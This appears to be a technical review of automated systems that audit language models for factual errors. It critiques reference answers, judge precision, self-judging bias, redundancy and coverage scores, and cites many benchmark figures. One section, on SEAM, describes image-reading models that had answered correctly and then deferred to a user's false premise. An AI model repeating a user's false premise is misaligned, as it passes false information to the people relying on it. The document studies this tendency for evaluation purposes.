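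But the students checked the answers only against the source paragraphs, which may be wrong or out of date. They also had context that the target model lacked. A question such as "How many matches did the club win that season?" is easy to check beside a paragraph about one club and one season, but nobody could answer it without the paragraph. A better check would give people the question alone, ask whether it has exactly one answer, and have them find that answer in another source. Rephrasing each question, as SEA does, doesn't help because every version keeps the same reference answer.

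Huang and colleagues report in the appendices to their paper that five computer science students reviewed each ProbeLLM question with its reference answer and supporting evidence. The students judged 93.6% of the questions answerable and 96.4% unambiguous, and they judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. ProbeLLM's questions did better on all three measures than those from the AutoDetect reimplementation, a difference Huang and colleagues attribute to ProbeLLM's web search and code tools.

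Wrong reference answers could explain only a limited share of the failures, given these figures. In the run on successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 failed 27% of the questions derived from MMLU seeds. If 6.4% of those questions had wrong reference answers and every one caused a false failure, they would account for about 24% of its recorded failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, which failed 86%, the limit is about 7%. Both limits assume the reviewed questions were typical of each audit. Huang and colleagues don't report separate checks for the questions that Claude and Llama wrote, so faulty questions could still explain Llama's higher failure rates.

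HalluHunter takes its reference answers from Wikidata, which *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* acknowledges contains errors and gaps. Gaps are a particular problem for open questions. If Wikidata lists only one of a person's three children, a question asking for that person's child would pass the test for a single right answer, and a model that named another child could be marked wrong. Multiple-choice questions can also have more than one right answer. If a question asks for a prime factor of 91 and the options include both 7 and 13, a model can choose a correct answer and still fail. The paper's description of how the program picks wrong options doesn't mention a check for this.

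The paper's appendix includes instructions for annotators to take 100 recorded failures, find the answers in reliable internet sources, and decide whether each response was actually wrong. This is the right kind of check, but the paper gives no result for it.

Scores below chance are another reason to inspect the failures. In the fourth adaptive round, Qwen3-32B without reasoning answered only 24.2% of 1,000 two-step yes/no STEM questions correctly, while the other eight models scored between 45.5% and 52.3%. If half the correct answers were yes and half were no, a model that guessed should score about 50%. The search can't push a guessing model below that, because past bad luck doesn't predict future guesses, so missing facts alone can't explain Qwen3's score. Qwen3 may have learned systematic errors, or given answers in a form that exact matching rejected. It's also possible that the reference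 answers were wrong or that the mix of yes and no answers was uneven.

### Matching and grading the responses

Even with a correct reference answer, a judge can mark a response wrongly. To choose a judge for open questions, HalluHunter's developers had three annotators compare 500 responses with the stored answers, and the annotators found 238 that didn't match. The developers then tested five automatic methods on the same responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that really didn't match, and recall is the share of real mismatches that the method flagged.

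| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling similarity (Levenshtein distance) | 72.6% | 99.2% |
| Shared words | 61.7% | 100% |
| Word embeddings | 72.8% | 91.2% |
| Sentence transformer | 78.2% | 97.9% |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 65.5% |

*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* uses the sentence transformer, which had the best combined score. Its percentages imply that it flagged 233 of the 238 mismatches, but also 65 of the 262 responses that did match. The audit would therefore mark about a quarter of correct open answers as wrong. The paper argues that high recall makes the collected errors comprehensive and trustworthy. It does make them comprehensive, but their trustworthiness depends on precision, and 22% of the flagged responses were correct.

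The matcher's errors do not explain the fall in accuracy over the adaptive rounds. If it made mistakes at the same rates as in the test, GPT-4o's real accuracy on open humanities questions fell from about 67% to about 10%, a larger drop than the recorded one (50.8% to 9.1%). This correction would be wrong if the search moved towards facts that the matcher handles badly, such as names with many accepted spellings. Finding out would require checking the matcher again on questions from the last round.

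A combination of methods would work better than any one of them. A June 2023 version of ChatGPT never labeled a matching response a mismatch, but it missed a third of the actual mismatches. An auditor could flag responses with the sentence transformer, count those that ChatGPT also rejects as mismatches, and have people check the rest of the flagged responses. In the 500-response test, that would have left people roughly 145 responses to read. A newer model would probably miss fewer mismatches. In Huang and colleagues' evaluation, people agreed with GPT-5.2 every time on whether a response matched the reference answer. But the sample size isn't given, and a perfect score on 50 responses would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, compared with about 1% for a perfect score on 300.

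HalluHunter also counts abstentions, such as "I don't know", as errors. Its prompts limit answers to "Yes" or "No", a letter, or a short phrase. The developers want to measure which facts the model can recall, though they accept that abstaining is often better than guessing in real use. This scoring makes sense for a test of knowledge, but a model that declines to answer hasn't asserted anything false, so an audit of false statements should count abstentions separately.

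### The same model as writer, judge and target

GPT-4o's lead in FACT-AUDIT may mean that it was the best fact-checker among the target models. But it also runs the audit, which could favour it in two ways. GPT-4o is likely to make the same mistakes in both roles, so a wrong reference answer may match its response and produce a false pass. It may also rate justifications more highly when they resemble its own. The system uses the same prompt for the reference answer and the target model's response, which makes a resemblance even more likely when GPT-4o is the target.

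Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased, compare this to the bias of human judges, and argue that their safeguards reduce it. One of their results is also evidence against a large bias. Qwen2.5-72B, from a different developer, received almost the same average grade as GPT-4o (7.17 against 7.21) and had slightly fewer correct verdicts marked down for poor justifications. If the judge strongly preferred its own style, Qwen would probably have done worse. But we can't tell from two similar grades how much any bias raised either one.

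Writing the questions gives GPT-4o less of an advantage in SEA, because the reference answers come from the source paragraphs and not from its memory. Song and colleagues tested each of seven models on the question sets SEA had built for all seven. GPT-4o scored highest on all six sets built for the other models, by about two to five percentage points. This could be because it knows more or because the style of question is familiar to it. It answered only 60.3% of the questions in its own set correctly, so writing a question didn't guarantee that it could answer it.

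GPT-5.2's results in ProbeLLM show no obvious advantage from writing its own questions. With TruthfulQA seeds, its failure rate on its own questions fell between its rates on Claude's and Llama's. With MMLU seeds, it failed 27% of its own questions and 26% of Claude's. These comparisons vary only the question writer, so they can't rule out a bias in judging.

An auditor could measure judge bias by having models from several developers regrade the stored responses with the target models' names removed. To test for shared mistakes, the auditor would also need reference answers from people or reliable sources. If GPT-4o's lead in FACT-AUDIT shrank under other judges, some of that lead came from the judging. If it shrank only with new reference answers, shared mistakes would be the better explanation.

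### Correct verdicts with failing grades

Two of Lin and colleagues' published examples show how different FACT-AUDIT's failures for poor justification can be.

In the first, GPT-4o was asked to check the claim that bamboo can grow up to 35 inches in a day. The evidence gave a maximum of 36 inches, or 91 cm. GPT-4o correctly answered "Factual", but its justification equated 35 inches with 91 cm, when 35 inches is 88.9 cm. The judge gave the response a 2, citing the wrong conversion and a lack of attention to the special conditions such growth requires.

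The response contains a false statement, so the recorded failure is strictly a factual error. But GPT-4o probably copied the 91 cm from the evidence and attached it to the wrong number of inches. If it can convert 35 inches when asked directly, the failure was in applying a known fact. The judge's other objection is weaker, because the response included the caveat that rapid growth may be limited to certain climates and conditions. This error of about 2 cm counts as much toward the failure rate as a wrong verdict on the whole claim.

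In the second example, the target model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received a claim that a private organisation had built a secret moon colony for celebrities, along with a simulated thread in which users doubted the story. It answered "Non-Factual", explained that no credible evidence supported the claim, and noted the users' scepticism. The judge gave the answer a 3 for not describing the scepticism in detail and not mentioning one user's comparison with a fake Mars mission, both of which appeared in the reference response.

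The judge identified no false statement in Claude's response. It marked the response down because the justification was less complete than GPT-4o's reference, although the prompt asked only for a justification and set no standard of detail. In an audit of factuality, this is a judging mistake. The grade could be defensible if the aim is to test how well a model explains its verdicts, but then the result shouldn't count as evidence that Claude gets facts wrong.

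In a third published example, Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected the claim that alligators live in New York's sewers and mentioned isolated sightings in the city. The judge accepted that there had been such reports and called the response "mostly accurate", but still gave it a 3. Of these three examples, only the bamboo response contains a clear factual error. Three hand-picked examples can't show how often recorded failures are factual errors, but they are a good reason to have people read a random sample of the failures before treating them as such.

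### When the question misleads the model

SEAM, the November 2026 system for auditing models that read images, deliberately searches for misleading questions. Most adaptive audits follow up on failures, but SEAM starts from valid questions that the target model answered correctly and rewrites them, sometimes adding a false premise. In the tennis example, the false premise was that the player's black shoes were white. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting raised the rate of valid failures from 14.90% to 27.67%.

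Starting from correct answers helps the audit's accuracy, because a reference answer that agrees with the model's response is more likely to be right. Rewriting the question can still introduce a new fault, so the new question needs its own check.

A failure on a rewritten question is harder to interpret. One view is that it shows suggestibility. The model had already given the correct colour, so on this view it had the information and deferred to the user. Training it to recognise colours better wouldn't help, but training it to correct false premises might.

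The opposing view is that the model's knowledge was weak from the start. A model that was sure of the colour might have corrected the user, and its earlier correct answers may have been partly luck. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 yes/no questions and guesses the other 20. It should get about 90 right, about 10 of them by luck. If an auditor asks those 90 questions again in new words, the model will fail about five of them even without a false premise. Some of the failures SEAM finds could arise this way.

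A control would help to separate weak knowledge from suggestibility. The auditor would reword each question twice, once neutrally and once with the false premise, and ask each version several times in separate conversations. If the model fails both versions about equally often, weak knowledge is the better explanation. If it is consistently right on the neutral version and wrong on the other, it is suggestible. In the tennis example, the model had correctly answered two differently worded questions about the shoes before it failed, which favours suggestibility.

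Either way, a user who reads that the player's shoes are white has received false information, so the failure belongs in an audit of what the model asserts. It should count as a fact the model lacks only if the model also answers the neutral question incorrectly. The judging rule should also cover responses that neither repeat nor correct the premise. For example, if a user asks who made the player's white shoes and the model only names the brand, the response leaves the false premise uncorrected but states nothing false.

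## Redundancy: when new test cases repeat old ones

An audit that records 30 real errors may have found only one weakness, because test cases can repeat the same wording, test the same facts, or expose the same failure mode. The failure rate would be the same if the audit had found 30 different weaknesses.

### Repeated wording, facts and failure modes

The invented audit of capitals had examples of each. "Which city is the capital of Nigeria?" and "Which city is the capital of Pakistan?" share most of their wording but test different facts. "Name the capital city of Nigeria" tests the fact about Nigeria again in different words. The wrong answers on Pakistan and Morocco concern different facts but probably share a failure mode, naming the largest city.

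HalluHunter's templates repeat wording by design, which does little harm if the facts differ. Repeated facts are more serious because they inflate the count of failures.

Different language models write some of the same test questions even without feedback from a target model. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote 35 questions each, and one of the researchers checked all 420 for duplicates. Eleven questions appeared word for word in the sets of two to six models, and another 36 groups each consisted of paraphrases of a single task with the same answer. Merging the duplicates left 346 distinct tasks, so about 18% of the set was repetition, with 23% for factual questions and 2% for creative ones. A second annotator might have judged some duplicates differently, but a purely synthetic test set clearly can't serve as a baseline free of repetition.

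### Why a search for failures repeats itself

A model that has just failed a question will probably fail a similar one, so the easiest way to record another failure is to ask almost the same question again. Suppose a model fails 90% of reworded versions of questions it has already failed, and 20% of questions on new topics. A hundred rewordings would add about 90 failures but reveal no new gaps in its knowledge, while a hundred questions on new topics would add only about 20 failures, most of which would reveal new gaps. A search that rewards every failure equally will therefore select the rewordings.

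The failures that SEA found were concentrated in a narrow range of subjects. Song and colleagues ran it on six models, starting from random Wikipedia paragraphs in any category, and summarised the failures under ten topics. Six of the ten were about sport, including baseball, swimming and college football polls. The others included music, railway projects and Russian districts. Wikipedia has many articles about sport, so the concentration may be partly due to Wikipedia's coverage rather than the search.

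### How the systems limit repetition

FACT-AUDIT relies on instructing the Prober not to repeat topics, which rules out much more than repeated facts. But the Prober's prompt includes only ten earlier cases, all from the current category, so for the thirtieth case in a category, the prompt leaves out 19 of the previous 29.

HalluHunter deletes used triplets from its pool, which is more reliable because it doesn't rely on a language model to avoid repeats. Deletion can still miss a repeated fact because Wikidata often stores a relationship in both directions. After a question about Donald Trump's child Ivanka, the pool may still contain a triplet giving Ivanka Trump's father. Deletion also doesn't prevent repeated failure modes. The search can keep returning to one weak relation, as it did with Claude 3.5 Haiku and prime factors, although *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* describes deletion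 as a way to ensure diversity.

SEA removes the paragraphs on which the target model failed, but another paragraph may contain the same fact. An article about a football club and an article about one of its seasons may both give the club's final league position for that season. *RARE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing document search, notes that real collections often repeat facts in this way.

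ProbeLLM's broad search, Macro, groups earlier questions by topic and steers the generator away from representatives of those groups. A few representatives can summarise hundreds of questions, so this method scales better than FACT-AUDIT's ten-case prompt. But the grouping ignores how the model failed, so Macro could move from capitals to mountains and find that the model has the same preference for famous names. ProbeLLM describes each error only after the search ends. If it did so during the search, Macro could steer away from known failure modes as well as known topics.

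A filter can remove repeated questions that a model generates despite being prompted to avoid them. *League of LLMs* (2025), a system in which language models test one another, stores a vector for every past question and compares each new question with the most similar past ones. If the match is too close, it discards the new question and generates another. It also rotates topics. An auditor could add such a filter to any of the four systems, but should exempt follow-up questions that repeat a theme on purpose, such as those from ProbeLLM's local search.

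### FACT-AUDIT's comparison with Pinocchio and LLMFake

Lin and colleagues tested FACT-AUDIT's redundancy against two fixed benchmarks: Pinocchio, which people curated, and LLMFake, which consists of misinformation written by language models. They drew 150 random cases from each of the three sources, 450 in all, and had three professional fact-checkers rate them on a three-point scale. These are the average scores:

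| Criterion | Pinocchio | LLMFake | FACT-AUDIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy (lower is better) | 2.03 | 2.31 | 1.22 |
| Diversity | 1.94 | 2.17 | 2.62 |
| Coverage | 2.14 | 1.65 | 2.58 |
| Readability | 2.86 | 2.43 | 2.91 |
| Fairness | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.56 |
| Suitability | 2.79 | 2.78 | 2.81 |

Agreement between pairs of annotators, corrected for chance, averaged 0.681. FACT-AUDIT has a large lead on redundancy, diversity and coverage, and little or no lead on fairness and suitability. Lin and colleagues attribute the low redundancy to iterative probing and the high diversity to the new categories that the Appraiser adds.

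The study can't support either explanation, because the annotators didn't rate a version of FACT-AUDIT without feedback. The Prober's ban on repeated topics could lower redundancy even if the Prober never saw a grade. Rerunning the audit with shuffled grades would test this too. If annotators found no more redundancy with shuffled grades than with real ones, the reduction would be due to the ban.

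The comparison also favours FACT-AUDIT because its cases cover three subjects, while Pinocchio focuses on complex claims and LLMFake contains only fake news. A sample from three subjects will usually look more varied than a sample from one, however the cases were written. Lin and colleagues cite the other benchmarks' narrower scope to explain their coverage scores. A fairer test would compare FACT-AUDIT's fake news with LLMFake and its complex claims with Pinocchio.

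The description of the scale is confusing too. Lin and colleagues say that 1 meant the poorest quality and 3 the best, which would make 1.22 a very bad score for redundancy. They treat it as a good score, probably correctly, since the same annotators gave FACT-AUDIT the highest score for diversity. But if some annotators rated the amount of repetition and others rated quality, the averages would be hard to interpret. The exact wording the annotators saw would settle this.

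It is also unclear what the annotators rated. If each of the three had given every benchmark a single whole-number score, the averages would end in .00, .33 or .67, but none of the redundancy scores does. They must have rated smaller units, perhaps individual cases. A rating of one case may reflect redundant material within it, such as two pieces of evidence that make the same point, rather than its resemblance to other cases.

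Random sampling hides repetition between cases. If the 150 cases came from a single audit of 990, the chance that the sample included both members of a duplicate pair is about 2.3%, and it is far lower if the cases came from all thirteen audits. Annotators looking for duplicates should read all the cases from a few categories in one audit. None of the six criteria covers repeated failure modes, and to find those, annotators would also need the target model's responses.

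### When repetition is useful

An auditor needs some repetition to establish a failure mode. A single wrong answer could be a fluke, and only failures on new facts can show that the error extends beyond one gap in the model's knowledge. Suppose a model errs on 10% of questions in general. If the auditor asks five new questions about a suspected weakness, three or more wrong answers would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. An auditor who tests hundreds of suspected weaknesses would still get a few false alarms, so the most important weaknesses deserve another five questions each.

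After the first several failures, further examples add little. Huang and colleagues express this in a formula for the utility of a set of failures. If nₖ is the number of failures in mode k and c is a cap, then

U = Σₖ min(nₖ, c).

Each failure adds one point until its mode reaches the cap, after which further failures in that mode add nothing. With a cap of five, 30 failures can have very different values:

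| How the 30 failures are distributed | Utility |
|---|---|
| 30 in one mode | 5 |
| 15 in each of two modes | 10 |
| 5 in each of six modes | 30 |
| 1 in each of 30 modes | 30 |

The last row shows a flaw in the formula, because 30 isolated failures score as much as six well-supported modes, even though one example hardly establishes a mode. Huang and colleagues offer the formula as an example of one that rewards both breadth and evidence, but it rewards evidence only in that a second failure in a mode is worth as much as a first failure in a new one. Requiring at least three failures before a mode counts would fix this. The 30 isolated failures would then score 0, and the six modes would still score 30.

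ProbeLLM doesn't optimise this utility directly, and many of its failures would exceed a cap of five per group. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it found ten groups averaging 10.8 failures each, so at most 50 of the 108 failures would count. For Llama 3.1 8B, at most 95 of about 239 would count. Some failures beyond the cap may still be useful, because the groups span all five seed benchmarks, including coding, and some may combine several failure modes.

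Too much repetition may also make failures less useful as training data. Huang and colleagues trained two models on mixtures of failed and correctly answered questions. Performance on error-prone questions improved as the training set grew to 150–200 examples, then levelled off and dropped slightly. The researchers suggest that redundant failures may have taught the models narrow patterns. Comparing training sets of the same size with and without the near-duplicates could test this explanation.

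### How repetition reduces precision

Repetition also makes a failure rate less precise than the number of questions suggests. Suppose an audit asks n questions in groups of m, such as m questions about each paragraph. Let ρ be the correlation between results within a group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give the same precision, is

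n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

One round of SEA has 40 paragraphs with 25 questions each, or 1,000 questions. If the correlation were 0.3, the effective sample size would be

1,000 / (1 + 24 × 0.3) = 1,000 / 8.2 ≈ 122.

At a failure rate of 40%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 independent questions, but it would be almost 9 for this round. The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration. A correlation of 0.1 would give an effective sample size of 294, and 0.5 would give 77. SEA also deliberately rewords questions, which should raise the correlation.

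Asking more questions about the same paragraphs would barely help. With 100 questions on each of the 40 paragraphs, the effective sample size would rise only from 122 to 130. Spreading the original 1,000 questions over more paragraphs would help much more:

| Paragraphs | Questions per paragraph | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 122 |
| 100 | 10 | 270 |
| 200 | 5 | 455 |
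| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

In SEA, asking several questions per paragraph helps identify which paragraphs to search near. An auditor who only wants an average failure rate doesn't need this information and should ask about as many different paragraphs as possible.

The spread of results across paragraphs gives a rough estimate of the correlation. If a model fails 40% of questions overall and the results are independent, the failure rates of paragraphs with 25 questions each should have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A correlation of 0.3 would raise it to about 28. Even with a good estimate, the formula would overstate how informative the sample is, because it treats the paragraphs as independent of one another, and SEA picks later paragraphs for their similarity to earlier ones.

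Margins of error computed by resampling have the same problem. Margalit and colleagues estimated theirs by repeatedly drawing individual questions from their set, and they warn that the duplicates may have made the intervals too narrow. Drawing each group of duplicates as a unit would correct for this.

### Measuring repetition automatically

Large test sets have too many pairs of questions to check by hand, since 1,000 questions form almost 500,000 pairs. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, automates the comparison for a fixed set of 200 questions. It breaks each question into overlapping runs of eight characters, then divides the number of runs that two questions share by the number that appear in either. At a threshold of 0.80, it found 38 redundant questions, all from one source on laboratory protocols. That leaves 162 effectively unique questions, and *FUSE*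 concludes that an interval based on 200 would be too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11.

This correction may be too small if the duplicates stay in the average. The largest group has twelve near-copies, so one underlying question counts twelve times. If the questions in each group always had the same result, the uneven group sizes would reduce the effective sample size to about 82, and the interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.56. The figure of 162 is right if the auditor deletes the copies before averaging.

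Character overlap also misses repeated facts. With spaces removed, "Which city is the capital of Nigeria?" has a similarity of 0.48 to the same question about Pakistan, but only 0.13 to "Name the capital city of Nigeria." The measure rates questions about two different facts as more similar than two questions about the same fact. Because HalluHunter builds questions from templates, the measure would mostly detect shared templates.

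*RARE* has a better method for facts. It first collects pairs of statements whose vectors are similar, using a low threshold so that it misses few duplicates. A language model then classifies each pair as factually equivalent or not. The method should flag the reworded Nigeria question as a duplicate, but not the Pakistan one. *RARE* applies it to passages in search tests, so an auditor using it on test questions would need people to check a sample of the decisions.

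Repeated failure modes are harder to measure because the questions may share neither words nor facts. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) compares behaviour as well as text, and treats two questions as redundant if they rank a group of models in nearly the same order. That requires answers from other models, which an audit of a single target doesn't provide. Two unrelated questions can also produce the same ranking because stronger models get both right.

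A more direct approach would apply *RARE*'s two steps to descriptions of the errors. The auditor would collect pairs of failures with similar descriptions and have a language model judge whether the target made the same kind of mistake in both. The auditor could then report the number of distinct facts and failure modes alongside the failure rate. The invented audit of capitals would have ten questions about nine facts, and four recorded failures involving three facts and perhaps one failure mode.

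## Coverage: what the test set reaches and what it misses

A test set with no repetition can still leave out most of what it should test. For example, ten questions about ten different capitals test only knowledge of capitals. Coverage is the share of a stated domain that the set reaches, and it depends heavily on what the auditor counts.

### What there is to cover

An auditor might count categories of claim, stored facts, failure modes, or the questions people really ask. A test set that asks for the capital of each of the 193 UN member states does very well by one of these counts and badly by the others:

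| What the auditor counts | Domain | What the set reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts | The capital of every member state | 193 of 193 |
| Stored facts | Ten facts about every member state | 193 of 1,930 |
| Categories of claim | Simple facts, comparisons, statistics and multi-step claims | One of four |
| Failure modes | All the ways a model gets facts about countries wrong | A preference for the largest city, but no errors about dates or populations |
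| Users' questions | What travellers ask a chatbot | Very little |

Published benchmarks have similar gaps. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with questions people had asked chatbots. The benchmarks focused on science and fact lookup, while users wanted broader practical knowledge and structured explanations. Such a benchmark could cover climate science thoroughly and still be a poor measure of how often a model misinforms its users.

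A test set can also neglect concepts that the model represents internally. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into many features that tend to match recognisable concepts, then scores how well a benchmark covers each one. For Llama 3.1 8B and questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people put their own questions to models, step-by-step mathematical explanations were among the best-covered concepts, while discussions of factual accuracy were among the worst covered. A set of real users' questions may therefore be a weak test of fact-checking.

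The right domain depends on the purpose of the audit. A developer who wants to repair a model needs to cover its failure modes, while someone estimating how much false information reaches the public needs to cover the questions users ask.

### HalluHunter's coverage score

*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* measures coverage by counting entities in the knowledge graph. Let V be all the entities in the graph and S the entities that the audit has visited. N(S) is the set of unvisited entities that a stored fact links directly to a visited one. With vertical bars meaning "the number of", the score is

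coverage = |N(S)| / (|V| − |S|).

This is the number of unvisited neighbours of the visited entities, divided by the number of all unvisited entities.

Take a graph with seven entities and five facts. Nigeria has links to Abuja (its capital), Lagos (its largest city) and the naira (its currency). Ghana has links to Accra (its capital) and the cedi (its currency). If a question counts as visiting both the subject and the object of its triplet, three questions give these scores:

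| Question | Visited so far | Unvisited neighbours | All unvisited entities | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Nigeria | Nigeria, Abuja | Lagos, naira | Lagos, naira, Ghana, Accra, cedi | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Currency of Nigeria | Nigeria, Abuja, naira | Lagos | Lagos, Ghana, Accra, cedi | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Capital of Ghana | Nigeria, Abuja, naira, Ghana, Accra | Lagos, cedi | Lagos, cedi | 2/2 = 1.00 |

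The question about Nigeria's currency tested a new fact, but the score fell because the naira was no longer an unvisited neighbour. The score reached its maximum after the question about Ghana, with two of the five facts still untested. If the audit tested those two, no unvisited entities would remain and the score would be zero divided by zero.

The problem is more obvious when one entity links to many others. If a graph consists of France and nine entities linked to it, an audit that visits only France with one question has tested one fact out of nine. It still scores 9/9, or 1, because all nine unvisited entities are neighbours of France. If the answer to the question, such as Paris, also counts as visited, the score is 8/8, which is still 1.

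The developers chose this score to keep the audit from concentrating on rare facts that are hard to reach in the graph, so it favours entities with many neighbours. A high score means that most of the unvisited entities are one link away from something the audit asked about. This is useful if a model's knowledge of an entity predicts its knowledge of the neighbours, but Sahu and colleagues found that using neighbours improved such predictions only modestly. The score doesn't measure how many facts, relations or failure modes the audit has tested, and it counts as covered only entities the audit hasn't asked about.

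### Coverage after five adaptive rounds

HalluHunter's developers compared the five adaptive rounds with random selection, using 5,000 questions per format and domain for each method. The adaptive figures are averages over the nine target models:

| Domain | Format | Adaptive | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | Yes/no | 0.442 | 0.408 |
| Humanities | Multiple-choice | 0.480 | 0.366 |
| Humanities | Open | 0.473 | 0.369 |
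| Social science | Yes/no | 0.530 | 0.530 |
| Social science | Multiple-choice | 0.523 | 0.551 |
| Social science | Open | 0.486 | 0.563 |
| STEM | Yes/no | 0.445 | 0.333 |
| STEM | Multiple-choice | 0.442 | 0.250 |
| STEM | Open | 0.437 | 0.280 |
| Average | | 0.473 | 0.406 |

(The adaptive score for yes/no humanities questions is probably a misprint. The scores for individual models average about 0.49, and none is below 0.458. Correcting it would raise the overall average to about 0.478.)

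*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* concludes that adaptive selection mostly maintains or increases coverage. That holds for the humanities and STEM but not for social science, where adaptive selection tied with random selection on yes/no questions and did worse on multiple-choice and open questions. All nine adaptive runs scored below random selection on both of those formats, so the shortfall doesn't come from one or two unusual models.

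The large lead in STEM is hard to interpret, because a random set can lose coverage as it grows. On multiple-choice STEM questions, the seed round of 1,000 random questions scored 0.306, while 5,000 random questions scored 0.250. The graph for each domain has about 10,000 to 12,000 entities, so thousands of questions can visit a large share of them. Every visited entity drops out of the count of neighbours, as the naira did. A search that kept returning to a few well-connected entities would leave more neighbours unvisited and could score higher than one that spread out. The published tables don't include the number of entities each method visited, which would help show whether this happened.

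The score is also far higher than the share of facts tested. Each domain has more than 500,000 triplets, so 5,000 one-step questions test less than 1% of them, whichever selection method is used. A set can also reach many entities through a single relation, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku's 831 questions about prime factors.

A small change would make the score easier to interpret. If visited entities counted as covered too, the formula would be

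(|S| + |N(S)|) / |V|,

which can't fall when the auditor adds a question. In the graph of Nigeria and Ghana, it would give 4/7 after each of the first two questions and 7/7 after the third. The hub would still score 1 after one question, so the auditor should also report the share of facts and the share of relations that the audit tested.

### Counting failure modes

Huang and colleagues measured coverage by failure modes instead of entities. They grouped the failures from ProbeLLM and the failures from existing benchmarks, and counted the groups. Multiplying the number of groups by their average size also gives the number of failures in those groups:

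| Target model | Groups, benchmarks | Failures in them | Groups, ProbeLLM | Failures in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 121 | 10 | 108 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 241 | 19 | 239 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 228 | 11 | 149 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 150 | 18 | 191 |

The failures ProbeLLM found formed 2.5 to 5.5 times as many groups as those the benchmarks found. Huang and colleagues conclude that ProbeLLM finds more varied and finer-grained failure modes.

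More failures usually produce more groups, because the clustering program needs several similar failures to form a group. Across the twelve target models, the correlation between the failure rate and the number of groups was 0.864. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that weaker models fail in more varied ways, but the number of groups would probably rise with the number of failures even if the variety stayed the same. The number of failures doesn't explain ProbeLLM's lead over the benchmarks, though, because for three of the four models, the benchmark groups contained more failures than ProbeLLM's groups.

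The clustering method is a more plausible source of bias. If ProbeLLM's local search writes ten variations on one question and the model fails them all, those failures can form their own small group. Benchmark questions are less likely to be variations on one another, so failures on them may merge into a few broad groups or remain ungrouped. ProbeLLM could therefore produce more groups without finding more ways the model fails.

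Huang and colleagues controlled for the number of failures by mixing equal numbers from ProbeLLM and the benchmarks and grouping them together. Only a small fraction of the groups contained failures from both sources, and many contained only ProbeLLM's. This is better evidence than the separate counts, because both sources contributed equally to a single grouping. But variations on one question would still form their own groups, and a failure mode that the benchmarks had exposed only once or twice might not be counted. Keeping only one failure from each set of variations before mixing would remove much of this bias.

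In one test, annotators saw four failures from one group and one from another, and they picked out the odd one 93.3% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The groups are therefore coherent, but annotators could have succeeded by noticing a change of subject. To test whether two groups are different failure modes, annotators would have to compare the errors without being influenced by the topics.

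Huang and colleagues varied the clustering settings, including the minimum group size (3, 6, 9, 12 and 15), and measured whether pairs of failures stayed together but not how the number of groups changed. That number could change a lot, because ProbeLLM's groups averaged between 10.6 and 13.6 failures, and many of them would have to merge or disappear at a minimum size of 15. The benchmark groups averaged between 25 and 114 failures and would be much more likely to remain. Supporting a claim of 10 groups against 4 requires the count at every setting.

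The number of failure groups also depends on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2's failures formed 5 groups when GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and 10 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, although the failure rates were similar (29% and 32%). When Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, the failures again formed 10 groups, but the failure rate rose to 46%. Either GPT-5.2's own questions missed some of its weaknesses, or the writers' styles affected the grouping. In both cases, the number of groups found in one audit is not the number of failure modes the model has.

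A count of known modes also gives no direct estimate of how many remain unknown. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this by calculating an upper limit on the probability of a failure mode that testing has not yet revealed. It compares its limit with limits based on the Good–Turing estimate, which an auditor can work out by hand. If n is the number of test cases and n₁ the number of failure modes that appeared exactly once, the probability that the next case reveals a new mode is roughly

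n₁ / n.

If 300 questions reveal 12 failure modes, six of them only once, the estimate is 6/300, or 2%. That could mean one moderately common mode or hundreds of rare ones. In the experiments, the paper's own limit was correct at least 95% of the time, as intended. The Good–Turing limits were correct every time, which suggests that they were more cautious than necessary.

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the auditor draws every case independently from the same population. An adaptive search breaks this assumption because it favours cases similar to earlier failures. An auditor could still apply the estimate to a separate random sample, and the result would describe the population sampled, such as the triplets in one knowledge graph.

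### How a search can miss a whole region

An adaptive audit gets evidence only from the questions it has asked. It starts from particular seeds, moves towards the errors it finds, and can't test facts missing from its source. If a model has a serious weakness far from the seeds, and no chain of similar failures leads there, the audit may never find it.

SEA is the clearest case of coverage that depends heavily on the starting point. Its first batch is 40 random paragraphs, which would miss a weak area making up 1% of all paragraphs about 67% of the time. Every later batch follows earlier errors, and in 20 steps SEA selects at most 800 paragraphs, about one in 36,000.

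Song and colleagues tested this with the run that started from paragraphs drawn at random from the whole store, rather than evenly from each category. The failures shifted towards sport, transport and music, and they acknowledge that SEA's results depend on the initial set. Neither starting set is neutral, because drawing evenly gives small categories more weight than their share of Wikipedia, while drawing from the whole store favours subjects with many paragraphs.

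An audit can keep choosing some questions at random to widen its coverage. HalluHunter does this after correct answers, and its average coverage score rose from about 0.35 in the seed round to 0.473 in the last. But it chooses fewer random questions as the model does worse. In round 4, GPT-4o answered 8.8% of open humanities questions correctly, so the published rule would choose only about 70 of the next 1,000 questions at random, compared with about 406 after the seed round. The chance of reaching an area that contains 1% of the facts is about 98% with 406 random questions and about 50% with 70. Reserving a fixed share of each round for random questions would prevent this decline.

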